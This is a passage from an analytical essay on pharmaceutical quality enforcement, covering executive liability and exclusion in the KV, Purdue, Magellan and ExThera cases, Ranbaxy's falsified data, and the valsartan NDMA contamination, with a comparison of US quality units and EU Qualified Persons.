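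These are allegations, whereas Hermelin admitted in the plea agreement that KV had shipped misbranded morphine in 2007 and 2008. If the allegations are true, this is a clear case of a chief executive trying to take over the quality unit's job. Hermelin was also KV's controlling shareholder, so a head of quality who objected had hardly anyone to appeal to. The company fired him as chief executive, but he was still on the board in November 2010.

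### How exclusion removed KV's owner

In March 2010 KV's subsidiary Ethex pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $27.6 million. KV's own investigation had found oversized tablets of a heart drug and of a stimulant that doctors prescribe to children with attention deficit disorder. Ethex intentionally did not report this to FDA, according to the Justice Department's *KV Pharmaceutical Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Two Felonies Regarding Oversized Drugs*. The Tan Sheet's *KV Pharmaceutical fined $600,000 in misdemeanor violation* reported that KV had earlier pleaded guilty over misbranded drugs and a failure to file the same kind of report.

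After the felony pleas, Ethex expected to be excluded from federal health programmes such as Medicare, which covers older Americans, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. KV closed the subsidiary on the day of the plea and later dissolved it. The exclusion risk fell on Ethex, while KV kept the rights to Ethex's generic drugs and the ability to make them.

Companies commonly negotiate over which entity faces charges. Cooper (2019), a former FDA chief counsel, called the risk of exclusion a major reason for this in *Under the FDCA, Deciding Whether to Prosecute*. Cooper gave the same reason for deferred prosecution agreements, in which the government files charges but drops them if the company keeps its promises for a set period.

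In November 2010 Hermelin, KV's former chief executive, was excluded for 20 years. He was the first drug company executive excluded without a conviction, according to FDAnews' *Former KV Pharma CEO Excluded by OIG for Company Misconduct* (2010). The health department could also have excluded KV, but agreed not to if Hermelin cut his ties with the company. He resigned from the board, agreed to sell about 1.8 million shares, stepped down as trustee of family trusts that held KV stock, and promised not to influence how the company was run.

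Four months later Hermelin pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors. Besides the jail term, the judge ordered him to pay a $1 million fine and forfeit $900,000.

The threat of exclusion gave KV a strong reason to remove its controlling shareholder, which no GMP rule could have done. A quality unit is much safer without an owner who overrides it. But Hermelin left more than two years after the first oversized tablets were discovered, too late to help the people who had to decide about the tablets in 2008.

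### Purdue Frederick's three executives

The Purdue Frederick Company broke the law through what its salespeople told doctors about the painkiller OxyContin, and it would have done so even if its quality unit had released only flawless tablets.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), Purdue Frederick employees promoted OxyContin, with intent to defraud or mislead, as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company took in almost $3 billion from the drug during that time. In 2007 it pleaded guilty to felony misbranding and received five years' probation, a $500,000 fine and about $600 million in other monetary sanctions.

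Three senior officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding for failing to prevent the fraud. The court sentenced each to a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and ordered them to give up a combined total of about $34.5 million in pay.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that the three executives knew about the false claims, and the charging documents stated that they did not agree that they had known. The US attorney in charge later told a Senate committee that the misdemeanor charges were the right charges given the evidence.

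Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) argued that the Purdue case went well beyond earlier practice, in which FDA had limited the doctrine to executives who had been warned or otherwise knew of the violations. The government's Supreme Court brief in *Park*, which Cooper quotes, supports this. In it, the government said that FDA would ordinarily not recommend prosecuting officials unless they had failed to act after learning of possible violations. But this was only a policy, and the Purdue executives had no right to hold the government to it.

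### Why exclusion can cost more than the fine

Several months after the convictions, the health department's inspector general excluded the three executives for 20 years. Federal programmes do not pay for items or services that an excluded person supplies, so a drug company that sells to Medicare patients can't easily employ one. The executives' lawyer argued that exclusion had "effectively ended" their careers, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011). A trial judge thought this exaggerated because they could still work for a company that did not rely on public money. However, few drug companies fit that description.

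An executive who earns $1 million a year in the drug industry and could earn $300,000 a year outside it would lose $8.4 million from a 12-year exclusion. That is 1,680 times the $5,000 fine and 84 times the usual $100,000 maximum fine.

The inspector general cut the exclusion to 15 years because the executives had helped law enforcement combat OxyContin abuse. An appeals board cut it to 12 after finding no evidence in the record that the misbranding had harmed patients. The executives then asked the courts to overturn the 12-year exclusion.

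The main legal question was what Congress meant by a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", one of the grounds for exclusion. The executives argued that the offence itself had to resemble fraud, which requires a guilty mind, and that misdemeanor misbranding requires none. The D.C. Circuit held that the facts behind the conviction decided the question. Since Purdue had committed fraud and the executives had admitted having the authority to prevent it, their convictions related to fraud.

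The court also saw no significant due process problem. It reasoned that exclusion was not a criminal punishment and that the government could refuse to deal with officers who had failed to stop a fraud against it. This is a reasonable argument about contracts, but it hardly addresses the executives' complaint, since a person who loses a career probably doesn't care much whether the law calls the loss a punishment. The Supreme Court had accepted strict liability crimes partly because the penalties were usually small. Ivanov (2016), in *When the Punishment Does Not Fit the Crime*, criticised exclusions after such convictions.

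The executives did win on the length of their exclusion. The normal exclusion for a misdemeanor is three years, and the department had justified 12 by citing earlier cases. Those cases all involved a mandatory exclusion with a five-year minimum, and either a felony or a Medicare fraud that led to imprisonment. The court found the explanation inadequate and sent the question back to the department.

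*Friedman* leaves some doubt about whether executives can be excluded when their companies make bad medicine without deceiving anyone. Judge Williams objected that the majority had not explained how closely a misdemeanor must be linked to fraud, and the majority replied that the executives had never raised the point. A second ground for exclusion covers misdemeanors relating to the unlawful manufacture of controlled substances, which might apply to a maker of morphine but not a maker of eye drops. An executive convicted over a dirty filling line, with no lies to FDA or customers, would therefore have a decent argument against exclusion on either ground.

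### Whom prosecutors charge

For decades after *Park*, prosecutors used the doctrine sparingly. Paul Hyman, formerly of FDA's chief counsel's office, told Reuters that prosecutors worried overuse would bring unwanted scrutiny from judges. The Purdue case marked a revival of the doctrine. Bentivoglio and colleagues reviewed prosecutions from the following decade and found that the government mostly pursued officers who allegedly knew about the violations or took part in them. They discuss these seven cases, in which the officers were convicted only of misdemeanors.

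| Case | Product | What prosecutors alleged about the officers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue Frederick, 2007 | OxyContin | They had authority to prevent the false claims | Probation, repayment of earnings, exclusion |
| Synthes, 2011 | Bone cement | They knew of unauthorised trials, in which three patients died | Prison terms of five to nine months for all four |
| KV, 2011 | Morphine tablets | The chief executive interfered with quality control after the discovery | 30 days in jail |
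| Osborn, 2012 | Pain medicine from a compounding pharmacy | The owner was responsible for equipment, procedures and training | No jail, small financial penalty |
| Jensen Farms, 2013 | Cantaloupes | They knew that a step to prevent contamination was missing | Prosecutors recommended probation |
| Acclarent, 2016 | Nasal device | They led or took part in marketing it for an unapproved use | A jury acquitted them of felonies and convicted them of ten misdemeanors |
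| Quality Egg, appeal decided in 2016 | Eggs | They knew of salmonella in the barns | Three months in prison |

Only Purdue and Osborn match the popular view of the doctrine, in which an executive is convicted without any alleged knowledge of wrongdoing. Even Osborn was close to the business, as the pharmacy's owner, president and chief pharmacist.

Skadden defends companies in such cases, and its lawyers wanted the Justice Department to adopt formal safeguards. Their finding that prosecutors had been restrained is more credible because it weakens their case for those safeguards. They also concede that nobody outside the government can count the executives whom prosecutors threatened but never charged.

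Only two of the seven cases, KV and Osborn, concerned how a medicine was made, and only KV involved a conventional drug manufacturer. The seven are not a complete list, and there seems to be no official count. But one such case in about ten years is very few compared with the 303 warning letters FDA sent over drugs and biologics in fiscal 2025 alone.

In 1976 Sam Fine, FDA's associate commissioner for compliance, wrote that as a rule the agency did not recommend prosecuting a company without also charging the responsible individuals. In more recent drug manufacturing cases, the company has usually pleaded guilty alone, as McNeil did. KVK Research, a generic drug maker in Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty to shipping adulterated drugs, according to the Justice Department's *Generic Pharmaceuticals Manufacturer Pleads Guilty, Agrees to $1.5 Million Criminal Penalty*. Prosecutors agreed to drop all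 charges against two individuals as part of the settlement, according to KVK Tech's *KVK Reaches Global Resolution of DOJ Litigation*.

### A policy against strict liability

Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed on 9 May 2025, disfavours strict liability prosecutions. It directs agencies to prefer civil and administrative remedies where feasible, and gave them a year to list the criminal regulatory offences they administer.

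The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, published a referral policy on 24 June 2025. Before referring a case to the Justice Department, according to Reed Smith, officials should consider four factors:

- the harm or risk of harm;
- what the defendant stood to gain;
- whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry;
- any evidence of whether the defendant knew of the rule and was generally aware that the conduct was unlawful.

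The last factor brings back much of what the Park doctrine leaves out. Hermelin might still have qualified for referral, because the tablets were dangerous, he owned much of the company that profited from them, and he ran a drug manufacturer with an earlier conviction. The Purdue executives would have had a better chance of avoiding referral. But the policy does not bind HHS, and a defendant can't enforce it.

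In a review published in May 2026, HHS identified 26 criminal regulatory offences across eight of its divisions and subcomponents, including FDA. Some require no proof of intent, and others do not clearly define the intent required. HHS nevertheless described criminal enforcement as an important tool for protecting the public.

It is unclear how far the order applies to Park cases. It targets crimes created by regulations, whereas Congress wrote the misdemeanor into the statute. But drug manufacturing cases depend heavily on regulations, which spell out most of what GMP requires. Ropes & Gray expects that the order could significantly reduce criminal enforcement if carried out as written. Neither the order nor the review can repeal the misdemeanor, which only Congress can do.

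The Justice Department has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated food and drug prosecutions nationwide. Some of its staff moved to a civil enforcement branch and others to a Health and Safety Unit in the Criminal Division's Fraud Section. Ropes & Gray warned that local prosecutors with less experience of food and drug law may have to do more of the work. The new unit started work on 2 December 2025. *DOJ Unleashes New Health & Safety Unit* (National Law Review, 2025), by lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson, describes it as a sign of much greater criminal risk.

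Both predictions could be right for different kinds of case. Fraud prosecutors are used to proving lies, and may well bring more cases against companies that hide things from FDA. They have less reason to pursue a manager who ran a bad factory but didn't hide its problems.

### Magellan and ExThera are felony cases

The two best-known recent cases against executives fit this pattern. Both concern medical devices, and both depend on intent.

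Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measure lead in blood. One of them, LeadCare II, was used for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017. The devices could give falsely low results, so doctors could miss lead poisoning in children. After discovering the malfunction, Magellan hid it and sent customers a letter telling them to leave blood samples for 24 hours before testing with one of the devices, which was labeled as giving immediate results. Prosecutors alleged that the chief executive, Amy Winslow, had edited the letter, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

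In March 2025 Winslow and the chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, pleaded guilty to felony misbranding. Reba Daoust, the director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs, pleaded guilty to making false statements to FDA. None of them went to prison. Winslow received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, although prosecutors had agreed to recommend a year and a day in prison. Maleknia received nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. Daoust received a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*.

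Winslow and Maleknia admitted to an offence that requires intent to defraud or mislead, and Daoust admitted to false statements, so prosecutors were not relying on their positions alone. Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, presents these as Park cases in *United States v. Winslow*, but the label is misleading.

The more serious offence in law received the lighter sentence. Hermelin was jailed and fined $1 million for misdemeanors that required no proof of knowledge, while Winslow was fined $10,000 and not jailed for a felony. But a felony conviction can bring mandatory exclusion from federal health care programs, so the overall consequences for the Magellan executives may have been more severe than their sentences alone.

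ExThera Medical made a device that filters pathogens from blood. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged Sanja Ilic, the company's former chief regulatory officer, with failing to report adverse events with intent to defraud or mislead FDA. These included the deaths of two cancer patients treated at a clinic in Antigua. ExThera had just secured $10 million and stood to receive millions more from distribution deals, and Ilic understood that a report could put this money at risk. Ilic agreed to plead guilty and faces up to three years in prison, according to the department's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*. The company signed a deferred prosecution agreement and accepted a $750,000 penalty and a forfeiture of about $5.7 million.

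The law firm Cooley described the charge against Ilic as a shift from chief executives to the people directly responsible for the conduct. One case is weak evidence of a shift, and prosecutors had charged people at that level before. In 2017, for example, they indicted the president of Pharmakon, a drug compounder, and the compliance director who reported to him (Justice Department, 2017).

No individual seems to have been prosecuted under the Park doctrine in 2026, although a small district court case can easily go unnoticed. *The Justice Department is still enforcing the FDCA* (Food Safety News, 2026) reports that the cheese maker Abuelito pleaded guilty that year over a listeria outbreak that put at least 13 people in hospital and killed one. The company had kept producing in insanitary conditions after FDA warnings, according to *From Warning Letter to Guilty Plea* (Regulatory Oversight,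 2026). Those facts resemble the ones that led to Park's conviction, but in this case the company pleaded guilty rather than an officer.

### What still deters an executive

Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive can earn a $100,000 bonus by keeping an unreliable tablet press running, and that a conviction and exclusion would cost the executive $10 million. The expected loss exceeds the bonus only if the chance of conviction is above 1 per cent, and for most executives it was probably far lower even before 2025. If the new policy cuts the chance from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000. Both are below the bonus, so the executive keeps the press running either way. On these figures the order changes very little, because the doctrine was already used too rarely to deter an executive who calculates this way.

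This calculation understates the deterrent. Many executives fear jail more than the odds justify, and defence lawyers have spent years telling them about Hermelin and the DeCosters. The risk is also much higher for an executive who has ignored a warning letter and whose product then kills someone. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who breaks the law in late 2026 could still be charged in 2031, under a president who might have revoked the order.

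The order may matter more in plea negotiations. In the Synthes case, prosecutors had evidence of deliberate wrongdoing but accepted misdemeanor pleas to avoid the time and risk of a trial. If misdemeanor charges are discouraged, prosecutors would have to prove a felony or drop the case, so some executives would face a more serious charge and others would face none.

Felony law still gives executives a good reason not to lie to FDA. It does much less to deter an executive who tells no lies but underfunds the quality unit and doesn't ask what happened to the failed batches. The misdemeanor covers that executive. If prosecutors stop using it, more of the personal risk falls on the quality and regulatory staff who receive the bad results and sign the reports, a group that at Magellan included the director of quality.

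## Ranbaxy and valsartan: the same factories before both systems

Lies to FDA led to a $500 million settlement with Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company, in May 2013. It was then the largest drug safety settlement between the US government and a generic drug maker, and a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges. Ranbaxy also supplied Europe, so American quality units and European QPs both relied on its records. Both also relied on Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made valsartan, the active ingredient in a common blood pressure medicine. In 2018 a customer found a probable carcinogen in Huahai's valsartan.

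Most evidence about the two systems comes from different factories, so differences in results may reflect the factories more than the rules. Studying suppliers that sell to both markets partly avoids this problem.

### False data at Ranbaxy

In 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's head of research, asked Dinesh Thakur, a manager, to find out how much of the data Ranbaxy had sent to regulators was false. Kumar then told a committee of the company's directors that the problem affected more than 200 products in more than 40 countries, and he resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to FDA that August under a false name.

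Ranbaxy's directors already knew about its problems, and the company still sent FDA false reports in 2006 and 2007 about when it had run stability tests. Telling senior people about problems faster, as companies in trouble with FDA often promise to do, would not have helped. K.C. Pharmaceuticals made that promise in 2026.

In 2008, three years after Thakur's first message, FDA barred more than 30 drugs that Ranbaxy made in India. Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree in 2011, and a court entered it in January 2012. The decree brought in outside oversight, as McNeil's had, and required Ranbaxy to ensure that its data were accurate, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013).

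The guilty plea covered seven counts. The offences were selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, failing to report drugs that missed their specifications, and making intentionally false statements to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013). The drugs came from plants at Paonta Sahib and Dewas (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013).

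The criminal penalty was a $130 million fine and a $20 million forfeiture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Generic Firm Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Cases Over Rx Manufacturing* (2013). The other $350 million settled civil claims. The government alleged that Ranbaxy knowingly sold drugs whose strength, purity or quality fell below FDA's standards, and that this led to false claims on Medicaid, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Adulterated Drugs Claims* (2013).

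Thakur had filed one of the civil suits and received more than $48 million, because American law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. EU law offers no comparable reward, but this difference is unrelated to quality units or QPs.

No Ranbaxy executive seems to have faced criminal charges in the United States. Some directors knew about the false data, and the Park doctrine doesn't require knowledge. But most of Ranbaxy's senior managers were in India. The extradition treaty between the two countries covers offences punishable by more than a year in prison, and the Park misdemeanor carries a maximum of one year. Prosecutors would probably have needed a felony charge, with proof of intent, to extradite anyone.

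Ranbaxy's former owners were eventually held liable for concealing the problem, but to the company's buyer rather than to patients. Daiichi Sankyo, a Japanese company that bought control of Ranbaxy in 2008, persuaded arbitrators in Singapore that the sellers had hidden how serious the problem was, and won damages.

### What a European QP could check

A QP who certified Ranbaxy's tablets for sale in Europe had one advantage over an American quality unit. The EU had not waived import testing for medicines from India, so a European laboratory had to retest each batch. If Ranbaxy had fabricated a passing result for a weak batch, an honestly conducted retest could have exposed it.

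A second test is much less useful against false stability data. Ranbaxy had reported stability tests as months apart when it had run some of them within days of each other. A laboratory that receives new tablets can't confirm in a week that they will last two years. Ranbaxy also had European subsidiaries, so the QP who certified an imported batch could be working for the company that had supplied the false records.

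European manufacturers also bought active ingredients from Ranbaxy to make their own medicines. The directive's import tests cover finished medicines, not ingredients, so the buyer's QP depends on the buyer's own tests, the supplier's certificates and an audit of the supplier, which Annex 16 allows someone else to carry out. Under 211.84(d)(2), American manufacturers can likewise accept a supplier's test results if they do at least one identity test themselves and periodically check that the supplier's results are reliable.

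Audits are a weak way to catch careful fraud. If a plant invents results for one batch in 20 and an auditor reads ten batch records, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is false. But a false record looks like a true one unless the auditor compares it with something else, such as the instrument's electronic log. If the auditor recognises only one false record in five, the chance of catching the plant falls to about 10 per cent per visit.

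Visits are also infrequent and short. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the EU's drug regulators, published industry responses in its *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020). AESGP, a trade association for makers of self-care medicines, wrote that customers sometimes struggle to audit a plant even every three years. It said some ingredient makers resist a two-day visit, restrict access to documents, or make several customers audit at once. Some charge fees, such as £5,000, and some refuse customers who buy too little. AESGP was responding to a proposal for more effective audits, so it had an interest in making them sound difficult. But the obstacles it described are specific, and a supplier with something to hide could use any of them.

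### Toansa: two regulators, two answers

In January 2014 FDA barred imports from another Ranbaxy plant, at Toansa, which made about 70 to 75 per cent of the company's active ingredients, according to GaBI Online's *European regulators give green light to Ranbaxy plant* (2014). *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (Gaffney, 2014) reported that FDA's inspectors had found extensive problems, including mishandled data. Staff had retested failed materials until they got an acceptable result, and had not reported or investigated the failures.

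European authorities suspended the plant's GMP certificate the same month. Fierce Pharma's *Indian authority withdraws Ranbaxy plant export permit* reports that on 26 March India withdrew the plant's "written confirmation", which certifies that exported ingredients meet the relevant manufacturing standards. So for about two months, a European QP could have held valid Indian paperwork for a plant that both American and European regulators had acted against.

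Inspectors from Germany, Ireland and the UK, joined by Swiss and Australian colleagues, then visited Toansa unannounced. According to EMA's *Ranbaxy, Toansa assessment concluded* (2014), the European authorities found a number of GMP deficiencies, but no evidence that any medicine on the EU market was of unacceptable quality or had put patients at risk. All samples of the medicines met their specifications. In June the European authorities decided to reinstate the certificate, but FDA kept its ban.

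The two answers could both be right about the same plant. FDA inspected first and found serious breaches of CGMP, which it could act on without finding a defective drug. The European team inspected after the company had made corrections, and the authorities wanted to know whether those corrections were adequate and whether patients had been at risk.

The samples are decent evidence that the medicines in European pharmacies were mostly sound, but weak evidence that Toansa kept honest records. A plant that hides one bad batch in 50 will still produce mostly good samples, and a QP needs to catch that bad batch.

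The European action began with FDA's inspection. QPs may have quietly rejected ingredients from Toansa before then, but EMA reported no case of a QP raising the alarm.

Dewas is the only plant clearly linked to both the American guilty plea and the European measures of 2014. Rediff's *Exports to EU from Ranbaxy's two plants to remain suspended* (2014) reports that in April exports to the EU from both Dewas and Toansa were suspended, and that an international inspection of Dewas was planned for June. Dewas still could not export to the EU when Toansa was cleared, according to domain-b's *EU lifts ban on Ranbaxy’s Toansa-made drugs* (2014). The two systems therefore came closer to agreement on Dewas than on Toansa.

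### A cheaper way to make valsartan

Huahai approved a new valsartan manufacturing process in November 2011 to increase yield and lower costs, according to *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the warning letter FDA issued after the contamination.

EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains how N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) can form when manufacturers make valsartan. They build part of the molecule with an azide, a highly reactive compound, and can destroy any leftover azide by adding sodium nitrite in acid. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down in water and release dimethylamine, which reacts with the nitrite in the acid to form NDMA. Scientists classify NDMA as a probable human carcinogen based on animal studies.

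The solvent and the nitrite each had a legitimate purpose, but combining them created a danger that a chemist who checked them separately could easily miss. FDA found that Huahai had not considered what harmful impurities might form when the solvent broke down, or whether it needed new tests for unexpected impurities, before it approved the change.

This attempt to save money does not explain all of the contamination. EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* (2018) reported that Huahai's valsartan from before the change contained NDEA, a related probable carcinogen. Huahai's investigation had concluded that only one process was affected, but FDA later found NDMA in batches from a different process that did not use the suspect solvent.

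### Why routine tests missed it

Valsartan's specification had no limit for NDMA, so a batch with accurate records could pass every required test and still contain a dangerous amount.

Dangerous amounts of NDMA are also tiny. FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* describes up to 0.096 micrograms a day as reasonably safe over a lifetime. The agency found as much as 20.19 micrograms in a 320-milligram tablet from Prinston, Huahai's American subsidiary. That is about 210 times the daily limit, but only 63 parts per million of the valsartan. International guidelines generally call for companies to identify an unknown impurity in an ingredient like this at 0.1 per cent, or 320 micrograms per tablet. They set lower limits for unusually toxic impurities, but a company has to suspect that such an impurity is present before it applies those limits.

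The other American companies that bought from Huahai did little better than Huahai's own subsidiary. Teva's single-ingredient valsartan tablets contained up to 16.55 micrograms of NDMA. The independent buyers' quality units had less reason to protect Huahai's sales, but they used much the same tests.

FDA's leaders said in January 2019 that NDMA was hard to detect in standard laboratory testing, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Updates Investigation into Sartan Products; Notes Drug Shortages*. But Huahai's laboratory already tested valsartan for leftover solvents by chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and shows them as peaks on a chart. The company told inspectors it had known of an unidentified peak where NDMA was likely to appear and had treated it as noise. Charts from batches it made in 2012 to validate the new process also had at least one unidentified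 peak in that area.

On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in the same kind of solvent test. The customer was probably Novartis, which found NDMA in Huahai's valsartan that month during routine testing, according to Fortune (2022). So the standard test could give a clue even if nobody suspected a carcinogen, but somebody had to ask what the peak was.

At least one person at Huahai may have suspected NDMA contamination. In July 2017, almost a year before the complaint, a scientist named Jinsheng Lin raised the possibility in an internal email to some company officials. The email became public through lawsuits in the United States. It makes it harder to describe NDMA as a complete surprise to the company, though it does not establish that the people who released each batch had read the email.

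EMA learned on 25 June 2018 that Huahai was notifying its customers of the impurity. Regulators across Europe received an alert the next day, and a formal EU review began on 5 July, according to *Incident Management* (O'Donnell, 2019). This response was fast compared with the Motrin recall at McNeil, but it came after six years of possible exposure to the impurity.

### How much cancer might it have caused?

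FDA and EMA both estimated the added lifetime cancer risk for a patient who took the highest dose, 320 milligrams, every day. EMA's *Update on review of recalled valsartan medicines* (2018) put it at one extra case per 5,000 patients after seven years. In September EMA kept that estimate but based it on six years, from July 2012 to July 2018. FDA estimated one extra case per 8,000 patients after four years, the time it then thought affected products had been on the American market.

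*Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (Spinei, 2019) gives a later worst-case estimate for NDMA and NDEA combined. The table converts all these estimates to the same scale.

| Estimate | Impurity | Years at the highest dose | Extra cancers per 100,000 patients | Extra cancers per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, August 2018 | NDMA | 7 | 20 | 2.9 |
| EMA, September 2018 | NDMA | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
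| FDA | NDMA | 4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| FDA | NDEA | 4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Spinei, worst case | Both | 4 for NDEA, 6 for NDMA | 29.5 | Not comparable |

The agencies estimated the NDMA risk at one in 5,000 and one in 8,000, mostly because they assumed patients had taken the drug for different lengths of time. Per year of use, their estimates are almost the same.

EMA's 2018 estimates used average NDMA levels, while the worst case used the highest. The September estimate also assumed that all the NDMA in the ingredient ended up in the finished medicine. In its *Statement on the agency's ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue*, FDA stressed that most patients had received much less NDMA than its estimate assumed. A patient who took this type of drug for four years would probably not have received a contaminated product every time.

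A Danish study of patients who had taken Huahai's valsartan offered some support for a low cancer risk, but it followed them for only 4.6 years on average, which is short for detecting cancer. Regulators advised patients not to stop treatment on their own, because uncontrolled blood pressure was more dangerous than the impurity.

Even the worst case is very hard to detect in patients. About half of people get cancer at some point, so 100,000 patients would have roughly 50,000 cases anyway, and nobody would notice another 30. Valsartan patients also had nothing to report, unlike McNeil's customers, who could complain about a musty smell. The difficulty of detecting the harm also makes it hard to win compensation. In the American litigation, a judge excluded as "pure speculation" an expert's testimony that valsartan had caused a patient's liver cancer, according to Law360's *VALSARTAN LOSARTAN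 AND IRBESARTAN PRODUCTS LIABILITY LITIGATION*.

EMA sets limits for these impurities to keep the added lifetime risk at or below one in 100,000. The estimated worst-case risk was about 30 times that maximum.

### Should Huahai have known?

FDA thought so, and said in its warning letter of 29 November 2018 that Huahai's quality unit had failed to ensure that staff investigated and resolved quality complaints. Besides the ignored peak, FDA described two batches of partly made valsartan that had failed a test for an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but never did. It reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

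In 2016, another complaint concerned batches of a different ingredient with too much of another probable carcinogen. Huahai took the batches back, reprocessed them and sold them outside the United States.

Huahai replied that predicting NDMA would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". FDA answered that common industry practice may not always be consistent with CGMP, but its leaders had earlier suggested the opposite, as Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* also acknowledged that nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA and NDEA, were "not previously recognised" as possible impurities in this class of drugs.

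EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies in Europe, took a position closer to FDA's. It argued that an existing international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities would have prevented the problem if companies had applied it properly. EFPIA had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it implies that the industry needs better compliance instead of new rules. The guideline dates from 2014, more than two years after Huahai approved its process.

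FDA has a stronger case about the unidentified peaks and unfinished investigations, because following them up required only ordinary persistence. It is harder to argue that any competent company would have predicted NDMA in 2011, since regulators and several other manufacturers also missed it.

FDA also had chances to examine Huahai more closely. Brennan (2018), in *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*, reported that FDA inspectors had recorded quality problems there in November 2016 and May 2017. BioPharma Dive described a Bloomberg investigation which found that FDA managers had overruled a 2017 recommendation, made after an inspection, to send a warning letter. FDA's leaders cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from such examples. A letter in 2017 might have made Huahai improve its investigations, but there is no sign that the inspectors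 knew about NDMA.

FDA placed Huahai on import alert in September 2018 and closed the warning letter in November 2021, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021). But when inspectors returned to the same site in late 2024, they found that the quality unit had departed from its rules for documenting laboratory work (FDA, 2024).

### The European lessons-learnt report

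European regulators published a report on the case in June 2020. In *Nitrosamine Impurities In Medicines*, Unger (2020) counted 40 recommendations in the report, 21 of them about revising guidelines. The regulators blamed the impurities mainly on manufacturers that did not understand their active substances well enough and had designed their processes badly. They also found that GMP inspections had not generally examined whether a company understood its process, so a plant could pass inspection by correctly following a badly designed one.

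The report's most awkward finding for QPs was that companies holding marketing authorisations, which usually buy their active ingredients from other firms, "may not have sufficient oversight of the manufacturing process", as quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Tackling Serious Impurities* (2020). The report also asked for more reliable QP declarations, in which a QP states that the maker of an active ingredient follows GMP.

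A QP may be unable to check the chemistry even with plenty of time, because makers of active pharmaceutical ingredients (APIs) can give regulators confidential details of their process without showing them to customers. AESGP argued that a buyer in this position has to "rely fully on the API supplier". The confidentiality makes commercial sense, but it means a QP can be responsible for a batch without the information needed to spot a dangerous reaction. EFPIA wanted regulators to make suppliers give buyers more of that information.

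Lantech, an Indian company, cleaned used solvent so that valsartan makers could use it again. In 2019, FDA found NDEA in solvent Lantech had recovered. A QP in Europe who had thoroughly audited the valsartan plant might still not have known about Lantech.

The QP's register didn't help much once the recalls began, either. Regulators needed to know which batches contained Huahai's valsartan, and some companies could not readily tell them. EMA had no central database linking ingredient makers to all the medicines that used their ingredients.

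Regulators then required every company with a chemically made medicine on the EU market to assess it for nitrosamines, test it if there was a risk, and change the process if necessary. By April 2025, regulators had addressed most of the report's recommendations. Once people knew what to look for, they also found nitrosamines in medicines for diabetes and heartburn. The required checks make another case like NDMA much less likely, but a new impurity from some other reaction could still get past a certifier in the same way.

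### Lies and omissions

Certifying Ranbaxy's drugs was difficult because the company's records were false. Personal responsibility gives a QP a reason to demand better evidence, and the EU's import tests supplied some. But even a QP who faces suspension can't read a laboratory log that the supplier has hidden. Unannounced inspections and insiders like Thakur are better suited to finding that kind of fraud because they don't depend on what the supplier chooses to send.

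Valsartan is a harder test because honest records alone would not have prevented the contamination. The American quality unit and the European QP both check a batch against its specification, and neither check covers an impurity for which the specification sets no limit. The best chance to prevent the contamination came in 2011, when Huahai approved the new process. After that, the best chance was for a laboratory to identify the strange peak. A QP or a good quality unit could have helped at either point by asking suppliers about process changes and unexplained results.

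The July 2017 email makes this distinction less clear. If the officials who received it understood the warning and kept quiet, valsartan's last year on the market looks more like the Ranbaxy case, with customers relying on a supplier that had not told them what it knew.

Two cases can't settle which system is better at either job. They involved different products, and different companies imported them into the two markets. The plants' inspection histories also differed. FDA had been looking into Ranbaxy since Thakur's message in 2005, while the European measures against Toansa followed an American inspection. Contaminated valsartan got past both systems for years, which gives little basis for ranking them.

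Both cases also became public because something went badly wrong. If a European laboratory failed an imported batch and the QP sent it back, the public would probably never hear about it. A count of imported batches that passed the exporter's tests and failed the European ones would be much better evidence about the QP system, but importers have little reason to publish one.

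## Which model better resists commercial pressure

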